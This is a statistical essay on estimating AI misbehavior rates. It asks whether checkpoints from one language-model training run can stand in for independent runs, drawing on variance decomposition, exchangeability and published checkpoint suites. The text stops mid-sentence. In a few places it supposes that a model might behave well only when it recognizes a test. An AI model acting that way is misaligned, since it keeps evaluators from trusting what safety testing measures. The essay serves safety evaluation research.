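# Can checkpoints from one training run stand in for independent models when estimating misbehavior rates?

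## Model-level and episode-level misbehavior

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before release, developers usually test a model for misbehavior, such as lying to a user, complying with a request it should refuse, or deleting files unrelated to its task. An episode is one conversation or task that the model carries out while its weights stay fixed. From the tests, developers compute a misbehavior rate, the share of episodes over a stated set of tasks in which the model misbehaves.

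That rate describes one model. It doesn't measure how often the same training method would produce a misbehaving model. Developers rarely have the evidence to estimate that, because they usually train a large model only once. They do have snapshots of the weights from many points in that training run, which they could count as extra models. Whether this is legitimate depends first on which kind of variation they want to measure.

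### Recipes, runs, seeds and checkpoints

From here on, "recipe" means everything the developer chooses about training: the data, the network architecture, the settings, and the post-training that turns a raw text predictor (a "base model") into an assistant. A run is one complete execution of a recipe.

Two training runs of the same recipe end with different weights because each starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both. Runs with the same seed can still end with different weights, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences grow over many thousands of updates. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed. After identical safety training, the new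 models differed from the original and from each other in which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) worked on them.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in a training run. Each checkpoint is a complete model. Anyone with the file can load it, give it ten thousand tasks and count the misbehaviors, so each checkpoint has its own misbehavior rate.

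### Two worlds with the same average

Suppose the models a recipe produces misbehave in 1% of episodes on average. Very different situations could produce this average. In a "uniform world", every run yields a model that misbehaves at random in 1% of its episodes. In a "lottery world", 99 out of 100 runs yield a model that never misbehaves, and the remaining run yields one that always does.

The difference matters because developers deploy a model as many identical copies. If 1,000 copies of one finished model each work on a separate task, about ten of them, chosen by chance, misbehave in the uniform world, and rarely more than twenty. In the lottery world, either none of them misbehave or all 1,000 do. The expected number is ten in both worlds, so it is a poor summary of the risk.

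Safeguards that rely on redundancy also perform very differently in the two worlds. If one copy does a piece of work and two more check it, harm follows only if all three misbehave. In the uniform world this happens once in a million cases, since 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001. In the lottery world the checkers share the worker's weights and therefore its fault, so adding them leaves the rate of harm at one in a hundred.

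In the uniform world, copies fail independently only if their tasks vary independently. If the 1% consists of a few prompts that always make the model misbehave, three copies given the same one of those prompts will all fail, regardless of how runs differ. The calculations below therefore assume that each episode's task is a new random draw from the stated set.

### The two-level model

Both worlds are special cases of one simple model with two steps:

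1. A run draws a misbehavior rate p from some distribution across runs.
2. Each episode of the finished model then misbehaves with probability p, independently of the others.

Let X equal 1 if an episode misbehaves and 0 if it does not. For a model with a given p, X has mean p and variance p(1−p). The law of total variance states that the variance of any quantity equals the average of its variance within groups plus the variance of the group means. With runs as the groups, this gives

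Var(X) = E[p(1−p)] + Var(p).

E[p(1−p)] is the episode-level variance, the unpredictability that remains when the weights are fixed. Var(p) is the weight-level variance, the spread in true misbehavior rates across the finished models the training recipe could have produced.

The table shows the results for the two worlds and for a mixed case in which one model in ten misbehaves in 10% of its episodes and the other nine never misbehave.

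| | Uniform world | Mixed case | Lottery world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate, E[p] | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Episode-level variance, E[p(1−p)] | 0.0099 | 0.0090 | 0 |
| Weight-level variance, Var(p) | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 |
| Total, Var(X) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Expected misbehaving copies in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 3.1 | 30.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance that three copies all misbehave | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

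The total is the same in every column because it depends only on the average rate, m. E[p(1−p)] equals m − E[p²], and Var(p) equals E[p²] − m², so the E[p²] terms cancel in the sum and leave m(1−m). A researcher with a thousand runs and only one episode from each could therefore estimate the average rate, but not how the variance divides between the two terms.

The mixed case shows why it isn't enough to check which variance term is larger. Weight-level variance is only an eleventh of the total, yet a triple failure is a hundred times as likely as in the uniform world. This happens because the terms scale differently. Among N copies of one model, the variance of the number that misbehave is N × E[p(1−p)] + N² × Var(p), so in the mixed case the weight-level term is the larger one once N exceeds 10.

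Var(p) is also the covariance between two episodes of the same randomly chosen model, which is perhaps the more intuitive reading. If Var(p) is zero, an observer who knows the recipe's average learns nothing new about the next copy from watching one copy fail. In the lottery world, the observer learns that the next copy will fail too.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, makes a similar-looking split. It samples one model repeatedly and divides the model's errors into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). Both parts describe a single set of weights, so neither measures how much a model from another run of the same training recipe would differ.

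### What episodes from one model can establish

Running more episodes of one finished model can make the estimate of that model's own misbehavior rate, p, as precise as desired. If the model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 episodes, the estimate is 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Running 100 times as many episodes would cut the standard error to 0.01 percentage points.

Running more episodes on one model does not make it possible to estimate Var(p). Suppose the model passes all 10,000 episodes without misbehaving. This practically excludes the uniform world, where such a record has a probability of about 2 in 10⁴⁴. But the record has probability 1 under a recipe that always yields clean models and 0.99 under one that follows the lottery world, so it barely favors the always-clean recipe. A million more clean episodes would not change that ratio. The model is still only one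 draw from the distribution across runs, so the usual formula for a sample variance, which divides by the number of draws minus one, would divide by zero.

If the developer will deploy only this model, its own p seems to be all that matters for behavior that shows up readily in tests. The spread across runs matters in two other situations. First, the developer may want to know what to expect from the next run of the recipe before paying for it. Second, the developer may worry that the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. Test episodes would then not measure its p in deployment, and the developer would have to reason from how often comparable models have turned out badly.

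### Why checkpoints look like a way out

The direct remedy is to repeat the training run. If a bad outcome occurs in one run in a hundred, a developer would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters (weights) took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. It estimates the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. Repeating that 299 times on the same cluster would take about 46 years and cost over $800 million, even though this model is modest by the standards of the largest developers.

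Checkpoints, by contrast, already exist. If a run saved 150 of them, we can measure p for each and compute the mean and spread. Capability researchers already do something similar. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) measures the noise in a benchmark score as the score's relative standard deviation over the last checkpoints of one run. The paper uses this measure because it needs no extra training and because, across benchmarks, it correlates with the noise from changing the seed.

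The two-level model does not include the within-run variance, which is the spread across checkpoints of one run. Each checkpoint is trained from the one before it, and all of them share one draw of starting weights and data order. They are also not exchangeable, meaning that their labels carry information about the outcome. The earliest checkpoints of a run produce gibberish, and the last ones produce fluent text. The within-run variance might be close to Var(p), but it could as easily be too small or too large. Researchers can test how the two compare because several groups have published their checkpoints.

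### What developers have released

The model for most such releases is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built for research on how language models change during training. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile (a large public collection of English text) and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Every run has 154 checkpoints:

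- one at step 0, before any training;
- ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 512;
- 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps, from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

A step here is one update of the weights, after a batch of about two million tokens (words or pieces of words). Models of all sizes are trained on the same data in the same order, which makes comparisons between sizes cleaner. But the original suite has only one run for each size and version of the data, so it cannot be used to measure variation between seeds.

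*PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, fills this gap for small models by adding nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, the suite has ten seeds per size, or fifty runs, each with the same schedule of 154 checkpoints. The seed changes both the starting weights and the batch composition. The suite stops at 410 million parameters because of computing costs. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention an earlier project that trained ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter model, but its checkpoints never became public.

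The OLMo family comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and its releases cover more of the process of making a usable assistant. For Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, Ettinger and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints from every training stage, each of which used its own data. This gives users many checkpoints to choose from. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, selects 21 from the main pretraining stage, the last at step 1,413,814, and 21 more from the two stages after it. The final weights need not lie on the path that the checkpoints trace. According to Ai2's model card, *Olmo 3 1125 32B*, the developers trained two versions of the middle stage and merged them before the next stage, then merged four late checkpoints to make the final model.

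Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid in March, again with intermediate checkpoints. The newest model family, Olmicro, was released on November 30, 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models: five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. The release has one model per size, so it adds many checkpoints but no repeated runs. Compute is a weak reason to omit repeated runs of the smallest models, since pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors. A laboratory with one such machine could train ten seeds in under two weeks.

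*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the main resource for repeated runs at a billion parameters. It includes models trained on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. Only the largest size, 1 billion parameters, has three complete runs per recipe; at the other sizes, the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the planned computation. Heineman and colleagues released another 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differ in data order and ten in starting weights.

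These numbers are large for checkpoints but small for runs. If true rates follow a bell curve across runs, three runs give a 95% interval for the standard deviation from about half the observed value to six times it. Ten runs narrow this to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Even that is optimistic in the lottery world, where ten runs would include no bad model about 90% of the time, and 75 runs of a single recipe would still include none nearly half the time.

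Most of the public checkpoints are also base models, which have not been trained to refuse anything. Researchers have to post-train them to get misbehavior rates that resemble an assistant's. Chang and colleagues did this with the base models from DataDecide's 75 complete runs. They gave each one the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, and then collected 20 responses from each of the resulting 150 models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. This design provides both the repeated responses and the repeated runs that the two-level model requires.

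## What makes a set of models a valid reference class

A reference class is the set of cases whose observed frequency is used as the probability for a new case. A developer chooses one when they use the share of a run's checkpoints that misbehave as the probability that another model will. Every model belongs to many reference classes. A finished assistant, for example, belongs to the set of models its recipe can produce, the set of checkpoints from its run, and the set of all assistants released that year. Misbehavior may be common in one of these sets and rare in another.

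### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn raised the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He considered John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, and asked for the probability that Smith would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to two groups, and records of fifty-year-old Englishmen give a different answer from records of consumptives. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

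That advice gives no clear answer when a developer has run a recipe only once. The class of finished models from that recipe is narrow and plainly relevant, but it has only one member. The run's checkpoints are just as specific to the recipe, and there may be 150 of them, but it is disputed whether their statistics are reliable for a new run.

Philosophers often treated the problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that rival accounts, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief, also face it if they are to guide action. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. Smith then has one chance of survival given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman and another given that he has consumption, and both can be correct. Hájek concedes that a practical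 problem remains, because someone who has to act must still decide which condition to use. A developer can often decide by asking what decision the number will inform.

### Exchangeability

Choosing a class also requires a reason to think its members are informative about the new case. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981) describes inference as a step from a population to a new individual, and exchangeability as one way to justify that step.

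Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives a formal definition of exchangeability, the condition that labels carry no information about the outcome. If x₁, …, xₙ are the outcomes, then

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

for every reordering π. With two models, "the first is good and the second is bad" must be exactly as probable as "the first is bad and the second is good".

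Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose we draw two episodes from one model in the lottery world, where 1% of runs yield a model that always misbehaves. The model misbehaves in both episodes with probability 0.01 and in neither with probability 0.99, and it never misbehaves in only one. Swapping the episodes doesn't change these probabilities, so the episodes are exchangeable. They are far from independent, because if they were independent, the probability of misbehavior in both would be 0.0001.

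Exchangeability is still strong enough to support learning from past cases. De Finetti's representation theorem, which Bernardo reviews, shows that an unlimited exchangeable sequence behaves as if one hidden parameter, θ, had been drawn at random and every outcome had then been drawn independently given θ. For episodes of a single model, θ is the misbehavior rate p. Likewise, if the rates of separate runs are exchangeable, they behave like a random sample from one distribution across runs. The two-level model therefore rests on two judgments of exchangeability, one about episodes and one about runs. The second is easy to defend, because a seed is an arbitrary number and nobody would predict different behavior from seed 3 than from seed 7.

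Exchangeable cases need not be alike. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a 1972 objection that schools differ too widely to be treated as exchangeable. The post argues that this confuses "exchangeable" with "identical", and that schools may differ a great deal and still be exchangeable if the analyst has no information that tells them apart in advance. Bernardo's example is a drug given at several doses to men and women of different ethnic groups. The responses are not exchangeable as a whole, but they may well be within each combination of dose, sex and ethnic group.

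A checkpoint's step number is like the dose in that example. A comment under the blog post shows what an analyst loses by ignoring such a label. It compares two sequences of 24 results, each with twelve ones. The ones are scattered in one sequence and form a single block that ended nine results ago in the other. Under exchangeability, the prediction for the next result must be the same for both. If the ones were misbehaving checkpoints, few developers would accept the same prediction for both sequences.

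### Four questions and the classes that fit them

| What the developer wants to know | In the two-level model | Class that fits |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this finished model misbehave? | This model's p | Episodes of this model |
| How often will the model from a fresh run of the recipe misbehave? | A new draw of p, with average E[p] | Finished models from separate runs |
| How likely is a run to yield a badly behaved model? | The chance that p exceeds a stated limit | Finished models from many separate runs |
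| How often will this model misbehave after more training? | p at a later step of the same run | Earlier stretches of this run with similar length and settings |

For a finished model's own rate, direct testing is the main evidence. Bernardo's treatment of related groups gives a way to check how much other models could add. The best estimate is a weighted average of the model's own record and the average of comparable models. After n episodes, the weight on its own record is

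n × Var(p) / (n × Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]).

Bernardo derives this form for normally distributed measurements, and it also gives the best linear estimate of a rate when the group's average and variances are known. In the mixed case from the previous section, where one model in ten misbehaves in 10% of its episodes, the weight on the model's own record is n/(n + 10). That is half after ten episodes and 99.9% after 10,000. If the weight-level variance were a hundred times smaller, it would still be about 90% after 10,000 episodes. Checkpoints can therefore add little to a well-tested model's estimate, unless the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

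Estimating the misbehavior rate to expect from a new run requires finished models from other runs. One finished model gives an unbiased estimate of E[p] but no estimate of Var(p). The chance that a run produces a badly behaved model is even harder to estimate. If a model counts as bad when its misbehavior rate exceeds 50%, that chance is zero in the uniform world and 1% in the lottery world, although the average rate is the same in both. If n independent runs all turn out well, the 95% confidence upper bound on the share of bad runs is the value of q that solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. One good run gives a bound of 95%, which is almost uninformative, while 150 good runs give a bound of about 2%. A developer who counts 150 good checkpoints from one run as 150 independent runs would therefore claim a bound of 2% when the evidence supports only a bound of 95%.

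Checkpoints are best suited to forecasting how further training will change the same model. Suppose a developer plans another 10,000 steps on the same mix of data. A run of Pythia's length, 143,000 steps, contains 14 separate stretches of 10,000 steps, and the developer can measure how much p changed over each. These changes form the reference class, and the level of p matters only as the forecast's starting point. The checkpoints' shared starting weights and data order help here, because the forecast concerns the same run. Later stretches should count more than early ones, when the model was still learning to form sentences. The class no longer applies if the developer switches to different data or starts post-training.

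### Testing the argument for counting checkpoints

The usual argument for using checkpoints to estimate how often fresh runs would misbehave is that they are models from the same recipe, so the share of them that misbehaves estimates the recipe's rate. This treats checkpoints like items an inspector samples from a production line. For the comparison to hold, the checkpoints would have to come from the same recipe, have had the same amount of training, be finished, have no informative order, and be independent draws.

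Checkpoints from one run share a recipe only loosely, because a checkpoint from the middle of the run has gone through only part of it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues followed pretraining with a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, in which they deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning. Pretraining checkpoints predate that entire stage. An analyst can address this problem by comparing checkpoints from a single stage, but the resulting misbehavior rate then describes models from that stage, and the developer may not deploy anything like them.

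Checkpoints from one run can't meet the condition of equal training, because each has had a different amount. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for checkpoints of several OLMo models on a benchmark of how-to instructions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.09 at step 9,000, 7.10 at step 187,000 and 10.43 at the last pretraining step, 928,646. The natural fix is to use only late checkpoints, when scores have mostly levelled off, but how late they must be depends on the model and the measure. The 7-billion-parameter model still gained 1.59 points over the last fifth of pretraining, while the 1-billion-parameter model barely moved over its last 40%, from 1.51 to 1.59. Even that plateau is weak evidence that the smaller model had stopped improving, since a test on which it scores under 2 may be too hard to show its progress.

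### The finished-state premise

A late pretraining checkpoint still differs from a finished assistant, partly because of the learning rate, the setting that determines how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training so that the weights settle. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, treats this "annealing" as part of the middle stage, after the pretraining checkpoints. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, had the same problem when they compared public checkpoints, because each had stopped at a different learning rate. For their controlled experiments, they trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch for different lengths of time and lowered the rate to zero in each. That removes the confound, but it requires a new run for every data point, which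 checkpoints were supposed to avoid. Resuming from each checkpoint and lowering the rate over a short final stretch would take less compute.

The later stages can also matter more than most of pretraining. On the how-to benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gained 3.33 points between step 187,000 and the end of pretraining. Its score then rose from 10.43 to 22.29 in the middle stage and to 27.36 after post-training. These scores measure capability, but refusals change even more sharply between stages.

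*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared five released versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard safety test. One was the base model, and the other four came from successive points in post-training: after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, after a round of reinforcement learning, and at the end. The base model rarely refused, while all four post-trained versions refused nearly all the prompts.

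If an analyst scored every failure to refuse as misbehavior and pooled the five versions, the average would be near 20%, which matches none of them. Adding the pretraining checkpoints would push the average much higher, but the increase would only reflect how many base models the developer had saved. The comparison covers one small model and a small set of English prompts. It also doesn't isolate the effect of any single stage, as Labunets notes, because the stages differ in data and objectives. This matters little for the finished-state premise because the gap between the base model and the other four is so large.

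Defenders of checkpoints can reasonably reply that researchers could give each checkpoint the same post-training before measuring misbehavior. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares base models this way, testing them after pretraining and again after a standard round of instruction tuning that includes refusal examples. Chang and colleagues gave the models in their jailbreak study identical safety training, which served the same purpose. Shared post-training works in the sense that it turns every model in the set into an assistant whose refusals are worth counting.

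Post-training each checkpoint can be expensive. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, or roughly $440,000 at their assumed price. At that rate, post-training 150 checkpoints would use as much cluster time as 24 complete runs. The nine days include repeated attempts with different settings, so a single pass should take less time. If it took three days, 150 checkpoints would still use as much cluster time as nine complete runs, but ten late checkpoints would take 30 days, less than a single new run. Post-training is therefore practical for a small selection of checkpoints but hard to justify for a whole archive.

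"Identical" post-training is also ambiguous. Springer and colleagues post-trained intermediate checkpoints of three public models, tuning the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. After instruction tuning, the OLMo-1B checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on one instruction-following test, even though the base model had kept improving. They did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In their controlled experiments on small models, the same fine-tuning settings disturbed a model more the longer it had been pretrained.

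An analyst must therefore choose between giving every checkpoint the same settings and giving every checkpoint the same tuning procedure. Using the same settings can make checkpoints differ simply because the settings suit some better than others. Tuning each checkpoint separately takes more compute, and the recipe must then specify how the best settings are chosen. Springer and colleagues measured capabilities, so it is still unknown how much either choice would shift a misbehavior rate.

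Even careful post-training leaves some differences between models. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that models with matching behavior after supervised fine-tuning could still differ in how much refusal behavior they lost in the next stage, depending on the text at the end of their pretraining. Post-training also adds randomness. With one post-training pass per checkpoint, an analyst can't tell whether two checkpoints differ because of their pretraining or because of the order of the safety examples. Separating the two takes at least two passes per checkpoint, which at least doubles the cost of post-training.

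### Order and shared randomness

The order of checkpoints is informative whenever behavior drifts during training. Gelman's post suggests including the distinguishing information as a predictor in the statistical model. An analyst could fit a trend of misbehavior against training step and treat only the departures from that trend as exchangeable. This works if the trend has roughly the shape the analyst assumed. Even then, the trend is fitted to one run, and a run with another seed might follow a different trend.

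Discarding the checkpoints' labels would not make them a valid reference class for the finished model of a new run. Another comment under the post describes exchangeability as a choice about which information to use, and on that view a defender of pooling could shuffle the checkpoints and delete their step numbers. The shuffled checkpoints would be exchangeable with one another, and their frequency would be the right probability for someone given one of them without knowing which. But the developer is asking about a model that was not drawn from the old run's checkpoints.

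Checkpoints from one run also violate the premise of independent draws, and no analysis of a single run can fix this. Suppose the analyst keeps only late checkpoints, gives them all the same post-training and removes any remaining trend, so that they are exchangeable with one another. By the representation theorem, the share that misbehaves then converges to a value θ, but this θ is specific to that run. In the lottery world, the late checkpoints of a clean run are all clean, so the share is zero however many there are, even though the recipe's rate is 1%.

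Checkpoints from one run can stand in for independent models if they are exchangeable with the finished models of other runs, which is a weaker condition than full independence. Exchangeability means that swapping any two models in the combined set would not change the probabilities, so two neighboring checkpoints of one run would have to be no more alike in their behavior than the finished models from two different seeds. Researchers can check this with any public suite that includes several seeds.

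## How closely checkpoints of one run resemble each other

Late checkpoints of one run are usually much more alike than the finished models of separate runs, so they don't meet the exchangeability condition. Checkpoints from distant parts of a run can differ as much as separate runs do, but the earlier one has had far less training. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and small language models, and it concerns individual answers, not misbehavior rates.

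### Why neighboring checkpoints are alike

Training changes a model in small steps. With AdamW, a widely used training method, each step computes

new weights = old weights × (1 − ηλ) − η × u,

where u is an update based on recent batches of data, η is the learning rate, and λ is a small constant that shrinks the weights. A checkpoint saved 1,000 steps later is the earlier checkpoint after 1,000 such changes. AdamW rescales u so that its entries rarely get much larger than one, so the size of a step depends mainly on η.

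Training runs usually lower the learning rate η over time, often along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, the last tenth of the steps accounts for about 0.2% of the run's summed learning rates, compared with 20% for the first tenth. If it ends at a tenth of its peak, the last tenth of the steps accounts for about 2%. Evenly spaced checkpoints therefore tend to be much closer together at the end of a run than at the start.

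Van der Wal and colleagues found that consecutive checkpoints became more similar later in training in PolyPythias, their multi-seed extension of Pythia. They trained simple classifiers to read linguistic features, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal representations, then measured the angle between the classifiers for consecutive checkpoints. A smaller angle means more similar representations. The angle peaked near step 2,000, when the learning rate was highest, and fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training.

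The training path that neighboring checkpoints share seems to matter more to their resemblance than their common starting weights or data order alone. Chang and colleagues found that two runs that shared only their starting weights, or only their data order, agreed no more on which jailbreaks worked than runs that shared neither.

### Defining and estimating autocorrelation

Autocorrelation is the correlation between values of one series at different times. Let pₜ be the true misbehavior rate at checkpoint t, and let dₜ be its departure from the run's trend. For evenly spaced checkpoints, the autocorrelation at lag k, meaning k checkpoints apart, is

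r(k) = Cov(dₜ, dₜ₊ₖ) / Var(dₜ).

If r(1) is 0.9, a checkpoint that misbehaves more than the trend predicts is usually followed by another that does too. In the simplest model, each departure from the trend is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise, and r(k) equals r(1) raised to the power k. An r(1) of 0.9 then gives a correlation of about 0.35 between checkpoints ten apart. The speed of this decline determines the effective sample size, which is the number of independent checkpoints that would give the same precision. The definition of r(k) assumes that departures behave alike throughout the series, which is doubtful for a whole run because the learning rate decays. An analyst should therefore estimate r(k) separately for early and late stretches.

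The analyst first has to remove the trend. Suppose misbehavior falls steadily from 10% to 2% over a run, with independent fluctuations around that line. Early checkpoints lie above the run's average and late ones below it, so the raw series looks strongly autocorrelated even though r(1) for the fluctuations is zero. Fitting too flexible a trend makes the autocorrelation look too low, because the trend absorbs slow fluctuations that the analyst wanted to measure.

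The analyst must then subtract the episode sampling noise. A rate measured over n episodes differs from the true one by a random error with variance of about p(1−p)/n. These errors are independent between checkpoints, so they inflate the variance but not the covariance. The corrected estimate is

r(k) ≈ observed covariance at lag k / (observed variance − average of p(1−p)/n).

The correction can be large. Suppose the average rate is 5%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points around the trend, and r(1) is 0.8. With 1,000 episodes per checkpoint, the sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The uncorrected estimate of r(1) would then be about 0.28, and even with 10,000 episodes it would be only 0.67.

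This formula assumes a fresh random draw of tasks for each checkpoint. If the analyst reuses the same prompts, p(1−p)/n overstates the noise, because part of that variance comes from lasting differences between easy and hard prompts. Collecting several responses to each prompt solves this, because the variation among them measures the noise directly. Chang and colleagues used their 20 responses per prompt this way when they compared models. They correlated each model's results on odd-numbered responses with its results on even-numbered ones, then adjusted that correlation upward to estimate the reliability of all 20 responses. They then divided the observed correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. The same calculation would work for comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt.

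Even with these corrections, a short series gives a poor estimate. The analyst has to measure departures from an average or trend fitted to the same few checkpoints, which makes the departures look less persistent than they are. Like uncorrected sampling noise, this makes the checkpoints look more independent than they are. In the simple model above, with a true r(1) of 0.8 and no sampling noise, the standard estimate averages about 0.6 for 20 checkpoints and about 0.4 for ten. Saving checkpoints more often helps little, because precision depends mainly on how long the series lasts compared with the time a fluctuation takes to fade.

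Autocorrelation also compares a run only with itself, so a low value doesn't show that the run's checkpoints can stand in for other runs. Suppose half of a recipe's runs settle around a misbehavior rate of 2% and half around 8%, while each run's checkpoints scatter independently around its own level with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Every run then has an autocorrelation of zero, but across runs, the rates of two checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of 0.97 because they share that run's level.

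### The same rate from different prompts

A model's overall misbehavior rate can be stable across checkpoints while the prompts that cause misbehavior change, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 40 always cause misbehavior, 20 cause it at a random half of checkpoints, and the rest never do. The rate averages 5% and has an autocorrelation of zero, yet two checkpoints typically share about 45 of their roughly 50 failures. If the rate instead drifts slowly between 4% and 6%, its autocorrelation is high, even if entirely different prompts fail at each checkpoint.

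Two models can get the same score while giving different answers to many of the questions. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to the weights of a 77-million-parameter model at one checkpoint, then continued training the original and the altered copy on identical batches. When they made the change at step 2,000, the two versions ended up giving different answers to 28 of 200 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, although both scored 56.0%. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the answers. PIQA questions have two options, so a model that scores 56% is close to guessing on many of them, and those answers change easily. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, fewer than 0.5% of the PIQA answers changed.

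In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found larger shifts during post-training. They saved eight checkpoints while training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to solve math problems. They always took the model's most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain the changes. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 39.7% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Another 19% were solved by at least one earlier checkpoint but not by the final model, bringing the total solved at any checkpoint to 58.7%.

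Across their models and tests, this share ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. The highest figures come from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and chance probably explains much of them. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once. The OlympiadBench figures are more convincing because a lucky guess is much less likely on that test.

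A developer estimating a misbehavior rate needs to know how strongly the rate itself is autocorrelated across checkpoints. Most published comparisons instead measure agreement on individual answers, which is only indirect evidence of this.

### Evidence from image classifiers

This line of evidence goes back to Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), who studied in *Deep Ensembles* why averaging the predictions of separately trained networks works so well. They trained image classifiers from different random starting weights, mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and saved checkpoints along each run. They compared the networks' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They compared behavior using the share of test images that two networks classified differently. They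 divided this share by the error rate when comparing networks of different accuracy, because a network that makes more mistakes can disagree with another more often.

Fort and colleagues found that checkpoints of one run mostly agreed in their predictions, while networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more and had weight vectors nearly at right angles. On a map that places networks with similar predictions close together, the checkpoints from three runs formed three separate groups. Within a run, the weights often moved a long way without a matching change in predictions, so distance between weights is a poor guide to difference in behavior.

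Predictions still varied substantially within a run. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then tested them on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured how much the predicted probabilities differed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities. It was 0.384 among independent runs and 0.153 within a run, about 40% as much.

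### Agreement between language-model checkpoints

For language models, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that pick at random among four options agree on 25% of questions. If two models agree on 62.5%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

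They compared each new seed with the original run at the same step. On two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. They suspect the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong default answers. They also compared each run's checkpoints with its last checkpoint. In this comparison, kappa reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, held steady until step 10,000 and then rose until the end of training.

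At step 10,000, a checkpoint agreed with its own run's final model about as well as two finished models from different seeds agreed with each other. Part of that disagreement reflects what the checkpoint had yet to learn after only 7% of training, so the result is weak evidence that widely separated checkpoints are as varied as separate runs. The later rise in kappa does not give an autocorrelation at a fixed lag, because the distance to the last checkpoint shrinks as training proceeds. Kappa has to reach 1 at the end, when the last checkpoint is compared with itself.

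A cleaner comparison uses models that share part of their history but have had equal training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, copied partly trained models and trained each copy to the end on the same remaining data in a different order. They measured how much averaging the copies' predictions improved the prediction of new text. Identical models gain nothing from averaging, so the gain shows how much the models differ. If the copies separate after b units of training out of a total of T, the share of the independent-run difference that they lose is about

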